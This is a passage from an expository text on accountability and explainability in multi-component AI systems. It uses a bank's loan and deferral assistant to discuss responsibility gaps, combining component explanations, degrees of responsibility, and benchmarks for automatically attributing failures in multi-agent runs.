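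The reply works well if the bank's head of credit chose voting on the grounds knowing that this method could refuse customers whom every reviewer would help. It works less well for a particular refusal, because the head of credit chose a method for thousands of cases and may never have seen this one, whereas the dean can take over a single case. On accounts that Naumov and Tao discuss, a person with incomplete information is responsible for an outcome only if they had a way to prevent it and knew what that way was. The head of credit is therefore more clearly responsible for the method, and for checking how often it produces such refusals, than for this customer's result.

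Sometimes nobody chose the combination of actions that led to the outcome. Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each goes to one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for going to a particular place, but on this definition neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because the other place was no more likely to be right.

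The bank could end up in a similar position if separate teams each added a filter and the system blocked any request that failed one of them, without anyone deciding that it should. In this case, though, senior managers could have examined the whole system. If that was part of someone's role, that person is responsible for not doing it. If nobody had that job, the bank itself could be responsible on List's account, which holds that an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls its choices.

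List's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found very poor safety standards throughout the operating company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List suggests that powerful organisations should have to show they are fit to be held responsible before they receive a licence. But List concedes that the need to fill a responsibility gap does not prove that an organisation can fill it. In a freak stampede where nobody did anything wrong, there may be no responsibility to assign, and the crowd is too loosely connected to bear any.

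The reply is weakest when the parts belong to different organisations. Suppose many lenders independently become more cautious about thin files in response to the same loss figures, and the market-wide difference in approval rates grows to 0.41. No lender chose the combined result or could have prevented it alone, and the lenders do not form a single organisation. On Braham and van Hees's definition, each might still be responsible for its own contribution if it could reasonably have used a smaller penalty. List mentions regulators among those who may have an authorising role, but a regulator can act on the pattern only if someone measures it across lenders.

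Checking every possible outcome for voids in advance is impractical in a large system. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a proof by Jiang and Naumov (2025) that deciding whether a sequential process contains a void is Π₃-complete, and no efficient general method is known for problems in that class. They propose naming people to answer for each collective outcome, using the three lines of risk control used in banking. Those people would not have chosen the original combination, but once they know that it produces unjustified refusals and can change it, they are responsible for leaving it in place.

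## Combining explanations from several components

A manager who must answer for a whole system's decisions needs an explanation of the whole system, but usually gets separate explanations from the people who own its components. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. Its lending model uses the applicant's income and a credit score that the bank buys from an agency, and the bank explains that the score was too low. This explanation is accurate for the lending model but of little use to the applicant, because the score comes from another model and only the agency knows what lowered it.

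The agency could add that the applicant's short credit history lowered the score more than any other factor. But how much a longer history would have helped depends on both models. Only the agency can work out how much it would have raised the score, and only the bank can work out how a higher score would have affected the application. Someone has to combine the two explanations, which also combines any errors in them.

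### Multiplying slopes

Many explanation tools describe how a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. For a model g and an applicant with data z, a local linear explanation is the set of slopes w that minimizes the average squared difference between w·s and g(z + s) − g(z) over small random changes s. LIME, a popular tool, estimates such slopes by running the model on many slightly altered copies of the input. If the model is smooth, the slopes approach its derivatives at z as the changes shrink.

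The chain rule from calculus combines these slopes by multiplying them. If a rise of 1 in the length of someone's credit history raises the score by 3, and a rise of 1 in the score raises the lending model's output by 2, the longer history raises the output by 6. When a model takes several inputs from earlier models, the chain rule adds the effects of the different paths.

Now suppose three firms contribute to the loan decision. A data firm rates how regularly the applicant's income arrives, the credit agency uses this rating in its score, and the bank uses the score. Each model has a true slope of 2, so the slope of the whole system is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each firm overstates its slope by 10%, reporting 2.2. Multiplying the reported slopes gives 2.2³, or about 10.65, which is 33% too high. An applicant who needs 8 more points would conclude that raising the original input by 0.75 is enough, but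 would gain only 6 points.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. If one owner overstates its slope by 10%, another understates its by 10% and the third gets it right, the combined slope is 7.92, which is 1% too low. The table compares errors that all go in the same direction with independent errors that are equally likely to go in either direction.

| Number of models | Combined error if every owner overstates by 10% | Typical combined error if owners' errors of 10% are independent |
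|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 61% | 23% |
| 10 | 159% | 32% |

### The supply-chain theorem

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, proved an upper limit on the combined error. An AI supply chain is a network of organisations that contribute models, datasets or services to one product. Their example is a hiring tool whose developer relies on outside services to process CVs and recommendation letters, and must explain each hiring recommendation. They compare an end-to-end explanation, which someone with access to the whole system computes directly, with a supply-chain explanation, which the last developer assembles from its suppliers' explanations using the chain rule.

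The theorem covers a single line of d models. It assumes that the models are smooth, that their slopes have an upper limit, and that each owner's reported slopes equal the true ones plus random errors. These errors average zero, have the same variance σ², and are independent of everything earlier in the chain. Then

E[final error] ≤ C₃^(d−1) × E[initial error] + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2)).

Here E means the expected value, and an error is the squared distance between the reported and true slopes. The initial error is the error in the earliest model's explanation. C₄ is a constant that depends on σ² and on how steep the models are.

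The bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain only if C₃ is greater than 1. In the proof by Hopkins and colleagues, C₃ is the upper limit on any one model's squared slope, plus σ² times the number of values that each model passes on. With slopes of 2 and typical errors of 0.2, C₃ is 4 + 0.04 = 4.04. Much of this growth is harmless because the true slope also doubles with each model, so the error grows far more slowly as a share of the true slope (see the right-hand column of the table). For three such models, the true slope is 8, the theorem's limit on the typical error is about 2.0, and the actual typical error is 1.4.

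Combined errors can also distort which inputs look important. Hopkins and colleagues describe a chain in which every model passes its inputs on unchanged, so all inputs matter equally. If the chain has ten models and two inputs, and each reported slope is randomly 10% too high or too low, the combined explanation will make one input look at least 1.5 times as important as the other about half the time.

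The theorem does not cover the example in which every owner overstates its slope, because those errors don't average to zero. Real errors might well be in the same direction too, since owners may use the same explanation tool with the same settings, or their models may depend on the same earlier model. Hopkins and colleagues point out that developers usually know their direct suppliers but may not know how those suppliers are connected, so the bank might be unable to check for such overlap.

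### Simulated supply chains

Hopkins and colleagues then ran simulations with small neural networks arranged in trees. They varied each tree's depth (the number of levels) and width (the number of suppliers per network). Every network received the 12 original input values as well as its suppliers' outputs. In each of 50 trials with artificial data, they explained 100 inputs and compared the supply-chain explanation with one that LIME computed from the whole system.

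The two explanations agreed less as the trees became deeper or wider. The supply-chain explanation also made it harder for people to change their result. Someone following its recommendation would consistently have to move farther before the decision changed than someone following the other explanation.

The extra distance comes from moving in the wrong direction. If all the slopes are 33% too high, the recommended mix of changes is still right. But if the errors differ between inputs, an applicant might work on building a longer credit history when paying off a debt would have helped more. Hopkins and colleagues measured the difference in direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two explanations point the same way. If a model is roughly linear near the applicant, following an explanation with a similarity of 0.8 to the best direction increases the distance by 25%, and a similarity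 of 0.5 doubles it.

The simulations are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. LIME used only 50 or 100 altered inputs per explanation, although Hopkins and colleagues write that a fit can take hundreds or thousands. More inputs would have reduced the errors in both kinds of explanation, and probably the gap between them. The networks also had no realistic task, and the researchers note that untrained networks would have worked equally well.

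### Who can run the whole system

Hopkins and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a lack of access. The last developer can study its own model but has only its suppliers' reports about theirs. An organisation that can run every component doesn't need the chain rule, because it can change the applicant's income slightly, run the whole system and see how the result changes. A system with ten components inside one organisation may therefore be easier to explain than one with two components in different firms.

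The obstacle is sometimes cost rather than secrecy. If the credit agency sells scores through a programming interface, the bank could send it thousands of altered applications to see how the scores change. Hopkins and colleagues assume that developers would avoid this unless they had to, because it could multiply their costs by several orders of magnitude. At 1,000 queries per explanation, explaining 10,000 refusals would take 10 million queries, but explaining only the 50 that applicants dispute would take 50,000.

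For the assistant that refused the payment deferral, the bank can run all four components, including the rented language model. It could remove "I lost my job" from the message, run the system again and find that the refusal stays the same. The bank would need a test copy that can't send real messages, and the provider would have to keep the same version of the model available.

Such a test would not show which component dropped the job loss, so separate components with readable outputs are still useful to engineers. Some systems have no boundaries between components. When a company fine-tunes another developer's model, training it further on its own data, the two developers' contributions mix like a "blended soup", in the words of Hopkins and colleagues. The developers then can't supply separate explanations for the chain rule to combine, although either could explain the finished model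 by running it.

Hopkins and colleagues argue that where the law requires an explanation, policymakers must either keep supply chains short and narrow or demand more accurate explanations from suppliers as chains grow. If every owner errs in the same direction, keeping the combined error within 10% would require each owner to be accurate to within 3.2% when there are three owners, and to within 1% when there are ten. Giving the last organisation the right to query earlier models could be more practical than enforcing such limits.

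### Passing credit back through a series of models

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, developed a method for firms that won't give each other access to their models. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the people who produced it. To explain a model's output for an applicant, the method compares the applicant with another person, called the baseline. It replaces the baseline's details with the applicant's one at a time, and each detail's share is the average effect of replacing it, taken over every possible order. The shares add up to the difference between the two people's outputs.

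Suppose the applicant's result is 20 points below the baseline's, and the bank attributes 12 of these points to the credit score and 8 to income. The bank sends the 12 points to the credit agency. The applicant's credit score is 60 below the baseline's, and the agency attributes 45 of this to missed payments and 15 to a short credit history. It divides the 12 points in the same proportion, giving 9 to missed payments and 3 to the short history, and sends these figures back. The bank can now tell the applicant how much missed payments, the short credit history and income each contributed to the 20-point gap, and neither firm has shown the other its model.

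The shares add up to the right total if each firm's own shares do, so the total can't grow as slopes did in the earlier example. The method can still divide that total wrongly, because in general it only approximates the Shapley values of the whole system. The researchers prove that it is exact when every model is linear. The firms also have to cooperate and use the same baselines, so the bank and the agency both need data on the same comparison customers.

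The choice of baseline changes the explanation. In a model that predicted deaths, age and sex were prominent when researchers compared a 74-year-old man with the general population. When they compared him with other older men, physical activity mattered much more. A bank could compare a refused applicant with all applicants or only with those it approved. These comparisons answer different questions, and the bank should tell the applicant which one it used.

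Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested the method on a public set of credit records by training their own fraud, credit and bank models. Taken alone, the bank model depended heavily on the fraud and credit scores. Passing the attributions back through the other two models showed that the age of an applicant's oldest account mattered a lot to the fraud score, and the time since the last missed payment mattered a lot to the credit score. To check the explanations, they replaced the five details with the largest attributions and measured how far the prediction moved. The method performed about as well as the best alternatives that need access to every model, and ran several orders of magnitude faster. But no real companies took part, so the test doesn't show whether competitors would cooperate or report honestly.

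The researchers suggest that exact methods, or models that people can read directly, may suit high-stakes decisions better. They acknowledge that firms with proprietary credit models may be unable to use either.

### Hard limits

The bank's policy engine refuses deferrals above $500 without documents, and slopes explain this rule badly. At $620, changing the amount by a few dollars doesn't change the decision, so the slope is zero. The chain rule multiplies every earlier slope by this zero, so the combined explanation implies that nothing in the customer's message mattered. The supply-chain theorem avoids this problem by assuming that all models are smooth.

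Testing larger changes doesn't help much. If LIME sampled amounts up to $200 above and below $620, it would estimate that each extra dollar lowers the chance of approval by 0.24 percentage points. But only the dollar that crosses the limit has any effect, and a different range would give a different slope. Here the bank should give the customer the rule itself and the smallest changes that would satisfy it.

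Shapley values work better with a limit at the end of a system, because they can compare $620 with an amount below $500. A limit in the middle can still hide a cause. Suppose the credit agency passes on only a band from A to D, and the bank refuses everyone in band D. An applicant with a long credit history and a recent missed payment is in band D, and so is the baseline customer, who has neither. The long history alone would have lifted the applicant to band C, but the missed payment cancelled the improvement.

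If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, an exact Shapley calculation for the whole system assigns +0.5 to the long history and −0.5 to the missed payment. The method of Chen, Lundberg and Lee assigns zero to both, because it passes no attribution back through a value that is the same for the applicant and the baseline. Averaging over many baselines would restore some of the missing attribution, since other customers would be in other bands.

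### Text between components

The bank's interpreter takes text as input, and a sentence such as "I lost my job" can't be changed by a tiny amount to calculate a slope. A tester can instead delete or replace words and see whether the output changes, but a language model may produce different outputs from the same input. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that Shapley values lose their guarantees in this case, because they assume that the same input always produces the same output. If the interpreter labels a message an application in 60% of runs and a question in 40%, two runs on identical text will disagree 48% of the time. A tester who deleted an irrelevant word between the runs might wrongly conclude that the deletion had changed the result.

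When components exchange free text, there are no slopes to multiply. The nearest substitute is TextGrad, in which a language model criticises the final output and the system passes the criticism back through the components. Developers use it to improve prompts, not to explain decisions to customers, but both tasks require working out how much each component contributed to a result.

*TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the chain rule doesn't carry over. In calculus, a model's own slope and the slopes of earlier models are separate factors. A language model usually rewrites its input as new text, so a critic can't easily separate what the model added from what it received. The paper describes how this affects a system in which one component searches for information and another writes an answer. If the information is wrong, the criticism may be too vague to help by the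 time it reaches the search component, and it may also push the answer writer to invent the missing facts. If the answer writer is at fault, the criticism may cause a change to a search component that was working properly.

Feedback is harder to combine in long chains of components, according to Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*. It can grow exponentially if each component adds its own comments, which makes the useful part hard to find. If each component summarises the feedback instead, details are lost, and a correction to one comparison sign in a program can end up as advice to make the algorithm more efficient. The researchers write that these problems can appear with 10 to 20 components. To avoid them, they have a critic assess each component separately, and keep a change only if the system performs at least as well on test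 cases.

Huang and colleagues try to separate the faults that begin in a component from those it inherits. Each component adds its contribution to a shared record without overwriting earlier ones. A language model then sorts the criticism into these two kinds of fault and passes only the inherited ones further back. In a simplified model of this process, if the filter removes irrelevant criticism one time in five, the total never exceeds four times the amount that one component adds. Without a filter, 20 components would accumulate 20 times that amount. The method outperformed TextGrad on four benchmarks, but it relies on a language model to judge correctly where a fault began.

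A more direct solution is to have one reviewer examine all the steps together. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) describes a method called Trace, which gives a language model the feedback on the final result and a record of the relevant steps. The model then updates all the prompts in one call. This avoids the errors that build up when feedback passes from one component to the next, but it requires one organisation to have access to all the steps.

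### Reasons that other components can check

*Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) proposes combining reasons instead of numbers. Each subsystem records symbolic reasons for what it did, along with the facts those reasons depend on. The subsystems are arranged in a hierarchy and share one symbolic language, so other subsystems can check the reasons and use them in higher-level decisions. The system then assembles a mostly causal chain of reasons into an explanation for a person, in as much detail as that person needs. Gilpin's earlier work applied these ideas to self-driving cars.

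In the bank, the interpreter might record "application, because the customer asked to move a payment", and the policy engine "decline, because the amount exceeds $500 and there are no documents". A higher-level check could compare these reasons with a rule that staff must request missing documents before refusing, and block the refusal. The check could handle hard limits easily, because a reason can state them exactly. It would run before the refusal was sent, in line with Gilpin's aim of anticipating failures and not just justifying them afterwards.

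The shared language is also the main weakness. If it has no term for job loss, no component can list job loss as a reason or flag that another component ignored it. Firms that exchange components would have to agree on the terms and their meanings, which is hard for a phrase such as "suitable supporting evidence". Checks between components can find contradictions, but not a mistake they share, such as an amount that the interpreter misread and the policy engine then used.

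Gilpin's paper is a short outline and reports no tests. Its proposal is most convincing for components whose reasons are already explicit, such as policy engines. A language model's stated reasons may not be what determined its output, so someone would first have to show that the symbolic reasons match what the model did.

### Tests on language-model agents

For an agent that uses software tools, an organisation can test the whole system without combining explanations of its components. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs agents with different sets of tools available and uses the changes in their responses to estimate each tool's Shapley value. Ten tools have 1,024 possible combinations, so the method tries only a sample. It needs no access to the model's internal workings. On the API-Bank benchmark, the scores were consistent between runs and separated relevant tools from irrelevant ones.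 They show which tools contributed to a response, but not how one step led to the next.

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examined whether explanations built for single predictions can diagnose such sequences. For a simple model that sorted job adverts, the explanations were fairly stable. When the researchers altered the data slightly, the rankings of important words had a correlation of 0.86 with the originals, where 1 means identical rankings. For a neural network doing the same job, the correlation was 0.61.

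The researchers then studied a language-model agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another language model read the record of each run and marked six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the current state of a booking. It found lost-track errors in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. (These percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, although the paper's summary of the runs lists 28 and 22.)

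Finally, the researchers gave the six fault labels to a simple statistical model that predicted success, and used Shapley values to explain its predictions. This ranked the faults sensibly by how much they mattered across all the runs, but could not show where a particular run went wrong. It was a somewhat unfair test of Shapley values, because reducing each run to six yes-or-no labels had already removed the order of the steps. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that explanations of individual steps could be informative if they also recorded the agent's available actions and current state, and could be combined into an account of the whole run, but they did not test such a method.

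## Tracing a failure to a component

An engineer can find where a particular run went wrong by asking of each component whether the outcome would have been different if that component had acted differently. If the bank's interpreter misreads $260 as $620 and the policy engine declines the request, correcting the amount changes the decision, so the misreading is a cause of it. The reply writer's output is not a cause, because rewording the refusal does not change the decision.

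One way to test whether a component caused a failure is to ask whether the failure would still have happened if that component had acted differently. This test fails when the other components would have produced the same result anyway. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, gives the example of an election won 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so the test finds no cause. The paper therefore also counts a vote as a cause if the result would have depended on it after some of the other votes had changed.

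### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. This measures only causal responsibility, so it can apply to components as well as people.

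Suppose the bank has three filters that check each message independently, and any one of them can block it.

| What happens | Other changes needed before one filter is decisive | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrongly pass a harmful message | None, since any one of them could have stopped it | 1 for each filter |
| All three wrongly block a harmless message | Two, since both of the others must pass it | 1/3 for each filter |
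| One wrongly blocks a harmless message and two pass it | None | 1 for the filter that blocked it, 0 for the others |

Redundancy therefore dilutes responsibility for refusals but not for misses. If all three filters refuse a message, an engineer who corrects one and reruns the message will get the same refusal. If three teams each test their own filter, all three can truthfully report that fixing it alone would not have helped.

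Responsibility is diluted because any one filter can block a message, which is also why redundancy is useful. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. When all three filters correctly block a harmful message, each has degree 1/3, and any two could fail without letting the message through. If the bank instead blocked a message only when all three filters flagged it, the pattern would reverse, and each filter would have degree 1 for a shared wrongful refusal and 1/3 for a shared miss.

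The order of the filters also affects their degrees of responsibility. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's throw is not a cause of the bottle breaking, although it would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if the bank's filters run in sequence and the first one blocks a harmless message, the other two never run and have degree 0. Only the first filter's error appears in the log, so the bank may not discover a second faulty filter until it has repaired the first.

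The measure also fits people's judgements fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which it predicted how people assigned responsibility within a group better than the simple counterfactual test did.

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, because they are not shares. For the harmful message that all three filters passed, they add up to 3. A summary of many failures can likewise count every failure a component was involved in, or it can split each shared failure between the components. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models justify decisions under rules, reports both. Suppose the bank reviews 100 wrong decisions and finds that the interpreter alone failed in 40, the guard alone in 30, and both in 30. The interpreter was involved in 70% of the failures and the guard in 60%, which adds up to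 130%. If the bank splits each shared failure equally, the interpreter's share is 55% and the guard's is 45%. The involvement figures show how often each component needs attention, while the split figures are easier to misread as a division of blame.

### Who&When

Testing every component by hand takes too long when a run has dozens of steps, so researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, the task of identifying the component and step that caused a failure. Most of this work concerns systems of several agents. Each agent is a component that runs a language model in a particular role, such as searching the web or writing code.

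*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems that were trying to answer questions requiring research and software tools. Most of the runs are short and come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question. The other 58 are longer and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

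Three experts labelled each run with a "failure-responsible agent" and a decisive step. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusting to the correction. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one determines both labels. "Responsible" here means only that the agent caused the failure.

In Chockler and Halpern's terms, a decisive error has a degree of responsibility of 1. When the bank's three filters all pass a harmful message, all three errors are decisive, and the filter that ran first gets the label. When three independent filters all block a harmless message, correcting one changes nothing, so no error is decisive.

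Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the labelled agent and step. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it received the whole log at once. It found the right step more often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing.

The results were more useful in aggregate. On the long runs, the agent each method named most often was also the one the experts named most often. A bank could use such a tool to decide which component to improve first, though it would be a poor guide to what went wrong for one customer.

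### Results in 2026

Later researchers gave the judging model more information or a better procedure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the Who&When logs contain each agent's output but not all of its input. They judged that the logs were not enough to reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full inputs, configurations and the software to rerun the systems.

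With the full trace, a judging model that could search the records found the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and configuration details, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting the judge rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy to 33.3%. In these tests, the judge was given the correct answer to the original task. When it had to work without that answer, step accuracy with reruns was 27.6%. This condition may be closer to the bank's position when a customer complains and nobody yet knows what the right decision was.

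Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The judge identified 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. The other two systems in the benchmark did not show this pattern, but the same problem could arise in any design where an interpreter acts first and its errors become visible much later.

Another approach follows an error through the run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the step where the failure becomes visible and work backwards through the steps whose information it depended on. A language model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error entered, changed or disappeared. They also look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Finally, they select up to four candidate steps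 and ask the model which correction would have prevented the failure.

Knowing where information came from does not show which agent got it wrong. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents, but the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. BLADE examines such handoffs and judges whether the receiving agent introduced, inherited or repaired an error. Information about which steps depended on which gave mixed results when used alone. Adding the handoff checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of runs where the researchers tested this.

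Newer language models also do much better without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, directly asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to find the decisive step. The table gives the results for Who&When. If a study tested several methods or models, it shows the best figure in each column.

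| Test | Step, long runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Agent, short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o without the reference answer | 8.8% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 51.1% |
| Liao and colleagues, error propagation with GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, handoff checks | 31.0% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 66.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, recent models asked directly | 39.3% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 66.7% |

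The best current results identify the decisive step in roughly 30% to 40% of long runs and half of short ones. Liao and colleagues used the same model as the 2025 study, so their gain over it comes from the method. The recent models reached similar accuracy when asked a simple question. Small differences between the rows mean little, because the studies used different models and Zheng's percentages imply a test set of only 28 long runs.

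Zheng and colleagues also conclude that small open models often contain the information needed to pick the labelled step but fail to express it. They trained a simple classifier on one model's internal activity, and it picked that step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt for the same model. But the classifier learned from the benchmark's own labels, so it may also have learned regularities in how those labels are distributed.

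### Labels that are easy to guess

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time in its tests. Its main dataset consists of simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, where a failed run often ends with the agent giving up. In those cases, the dataset's labels fall near the end by convention.

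Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to look for a decisive step, after which the agent could no longer achieve the customer's goal. They found one in only 66 failures, or 11.1%. In the others, the agent had left something undone and could still have done it. On those 66 failures, always naming the last step as the decisive one was little more accurate than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that ignores the content of the run. The methods they tested did no better than such a rule on failures where the agent gave up, though several published systems clearly outperformed it on other data.

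The bank's original refusal is a failure of this kind. The assistant never asked for the employer's letter, and it could have asked at any point before the conversation ended. A tool that must attribute the failure to one step will pick one, even though the omission spans the whole conversation.

Artificial failures bring a different problem, because inserting an error can leave traces that identify the faulty step. *ReCast* (2026) describes how researchers built Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs, by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This gives good evidence that the inserted error caused the failure. To test for traces, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step's reasoning separately. It found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from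 two of the systems.

In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on those runs found the error at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, leaving the error where it was. The trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the accuracy of models without this training fell by at most 9.

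High scores on inserted errors are hard to interpret. BLADE's average step accuracy over five sets of runs was 57.6%, but it found 80.9% of errors inserted into Magentic-One runs and only 31.0% of natural ones. The researchers had removed the data fields that gave away the insertions, but the wording of the inserted errors may still have made them easier to find. Differences in the tasks and the length of the runs may also have contributed to the gap. A bank choosing a diagnostic tool should give much more weight to the results on natural failures.

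### Failures without a single correct attribution

All of these scores compare a model's answer with one correct step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no such step. Three experts independently reviewed 289 execution logs. They could mark as many steps as they liked, and for each one they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

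The researchers attribute this to analysts disagreeing about how the agents should have approached the task. One analyst may expect the system to search the web first, while another thinks it could reasonably start by writing code, so only the first would count starting with code as a mistake. Since either strategy might have succeeded, the analysts cannot tell from the log who is right.

Their benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them. A developer would start with the steps that all three experts considered faulty and treat the others as possible improvements. The researchers scored language models on how closely they reproduced this ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. The best single model scored 0.44 on runs from the hand-designed system and 0.79 on the shorter runs from automatically assembled ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining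 models from different companies raised the best scores to about 0.50 and 0.82. According to In and colleagues, models did so poorly at attribution in earlier studies because the benchmarks accepted only one answer.

The experts' disagreement is strong evidence against treating every label as a fact. It is weaker evidence that the models were already capable, because a ranking score counts partial matches and cannot be compared with step accuracy. Some of the disagreement may also come from experts overlooking errors. The longer runs averaged 33 steps, and an expert who missed an error might have agreed it was one after a colleague pointed it out.

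A shared definition probably also reduces disagreement. The experts who labelled TraceElephant used a common rule to name one component and one step. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The Who&When experts eventually agreed on every label, but they had been uncertain about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

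A shared definition may not be the right one, and the benchmarks use different rules. Suppose the bank adds a checker to compare the interpreter's record with the customer's message. The interpreter records $260 as $620, the checker approves the record, and the engine declines the request.

| Benchmark | Which step it counts | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The earliest error whose correction would have saved the run | The interpreter's misreading |
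| TraceElephant | The point where failure became unavoidable, including a reviewer's missed chance to correct an earlier error | The checker's approval |
| Naagarajan and Streif's dataset | The first action that put the goal out of reach or, if there was none, the point where the agent gave up | No true decisive step, since the bank can still grant the deferral, so the label falls on the point where the system gave up |
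| MP-Bench | Every step that any expert marked, ranked by agreement | Probably both the misreading and the approval |

An engineer following the rule for Who&When would repair the interpreter, while one following the rule for TraceElephant would repair the checker. Both components need work, and a bank that always followed one rule would keep neglecting the kind of fault that the other identifies.

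Further experiments cannot always settle such a disagreement. In the original refusal, the assistant could have asked for the letter before sending the request to the engine. The engine could have returned "documents needed" instead of "decline". The reply writer could have mentioned that a letter might change the decision. If the customer would then have sent the letter, each of these corrections would have led to a deferral, so each omission has degree 1. Rerunning the system could confirm that each correction works, but which one the bank should have made depends on what each team's job was.

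Assuming a single decisive step is more reasonable when a component breaks an explicit specification. If the customer wrote "$260" and the record contains "$620", the bank can identify the error without debating strategy. It can make more failures this clear by specifying beforehand what each component must do, including which one must ask for missing documents.

### Rerunning the system

Most attribution methods use only the log to infer what would have happened if an earlier event had been different. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that the log isn't enough to tell whether an earlier event caused the failure or merely came before it. Their standard requires evidence from an intervention in which the investigator restores the system to a point partway through the run, changes only the suspected part of the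 history, and lets the system continue.

The comparison also needs reruns without the change, because language models can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose the bank corrects the interpreter's record and 8 out of 10 reruns end in approval. If 3 out of 10 do so without the correction, the correction accounts for about 5 of the 8.

Restoring the system accurately is hard because a saved state can omit something that affects later events. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points, using a fixed program in place of a language model and software tools that failed at random. They restored each saved state several times, and copies of the same state always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the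 position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

An engineer who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was accurate. The practical damage is unclear, because the final outcome was the same in every case and the study did not test how a language model would have responded to the differences. The result still shows why a replay needs to be checked against the original run.

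### What an execution trace must contain

A rerun and a discussion among experts both require a good record. For the bank's system, the execution trace would need to include at least the following.

| What to record | Example from the bank | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Component and policy versions | The exact language model and prompt, the version of rule 14, the guard's settings | Rerunning the system as it was on the day of the decision |
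| Inputs as received | The customer's full message, the record that reached the engine, the source of each item | Separating a component that misread its input from one that received a wrong input |
| Intermediate outputs | The decline and its rule number, the draft reply, the guard's verdict | Finding the first output that departed from the specification |
| Overrides | A switch to a fallback model, a repeated attempt, an employee's correction with a name and reason | Separating what a component produced from what replaced it |
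| Surrounding state | The documents on file at the time, the results of software calls, random-number positions where available | Checking that a rerun matches the original |

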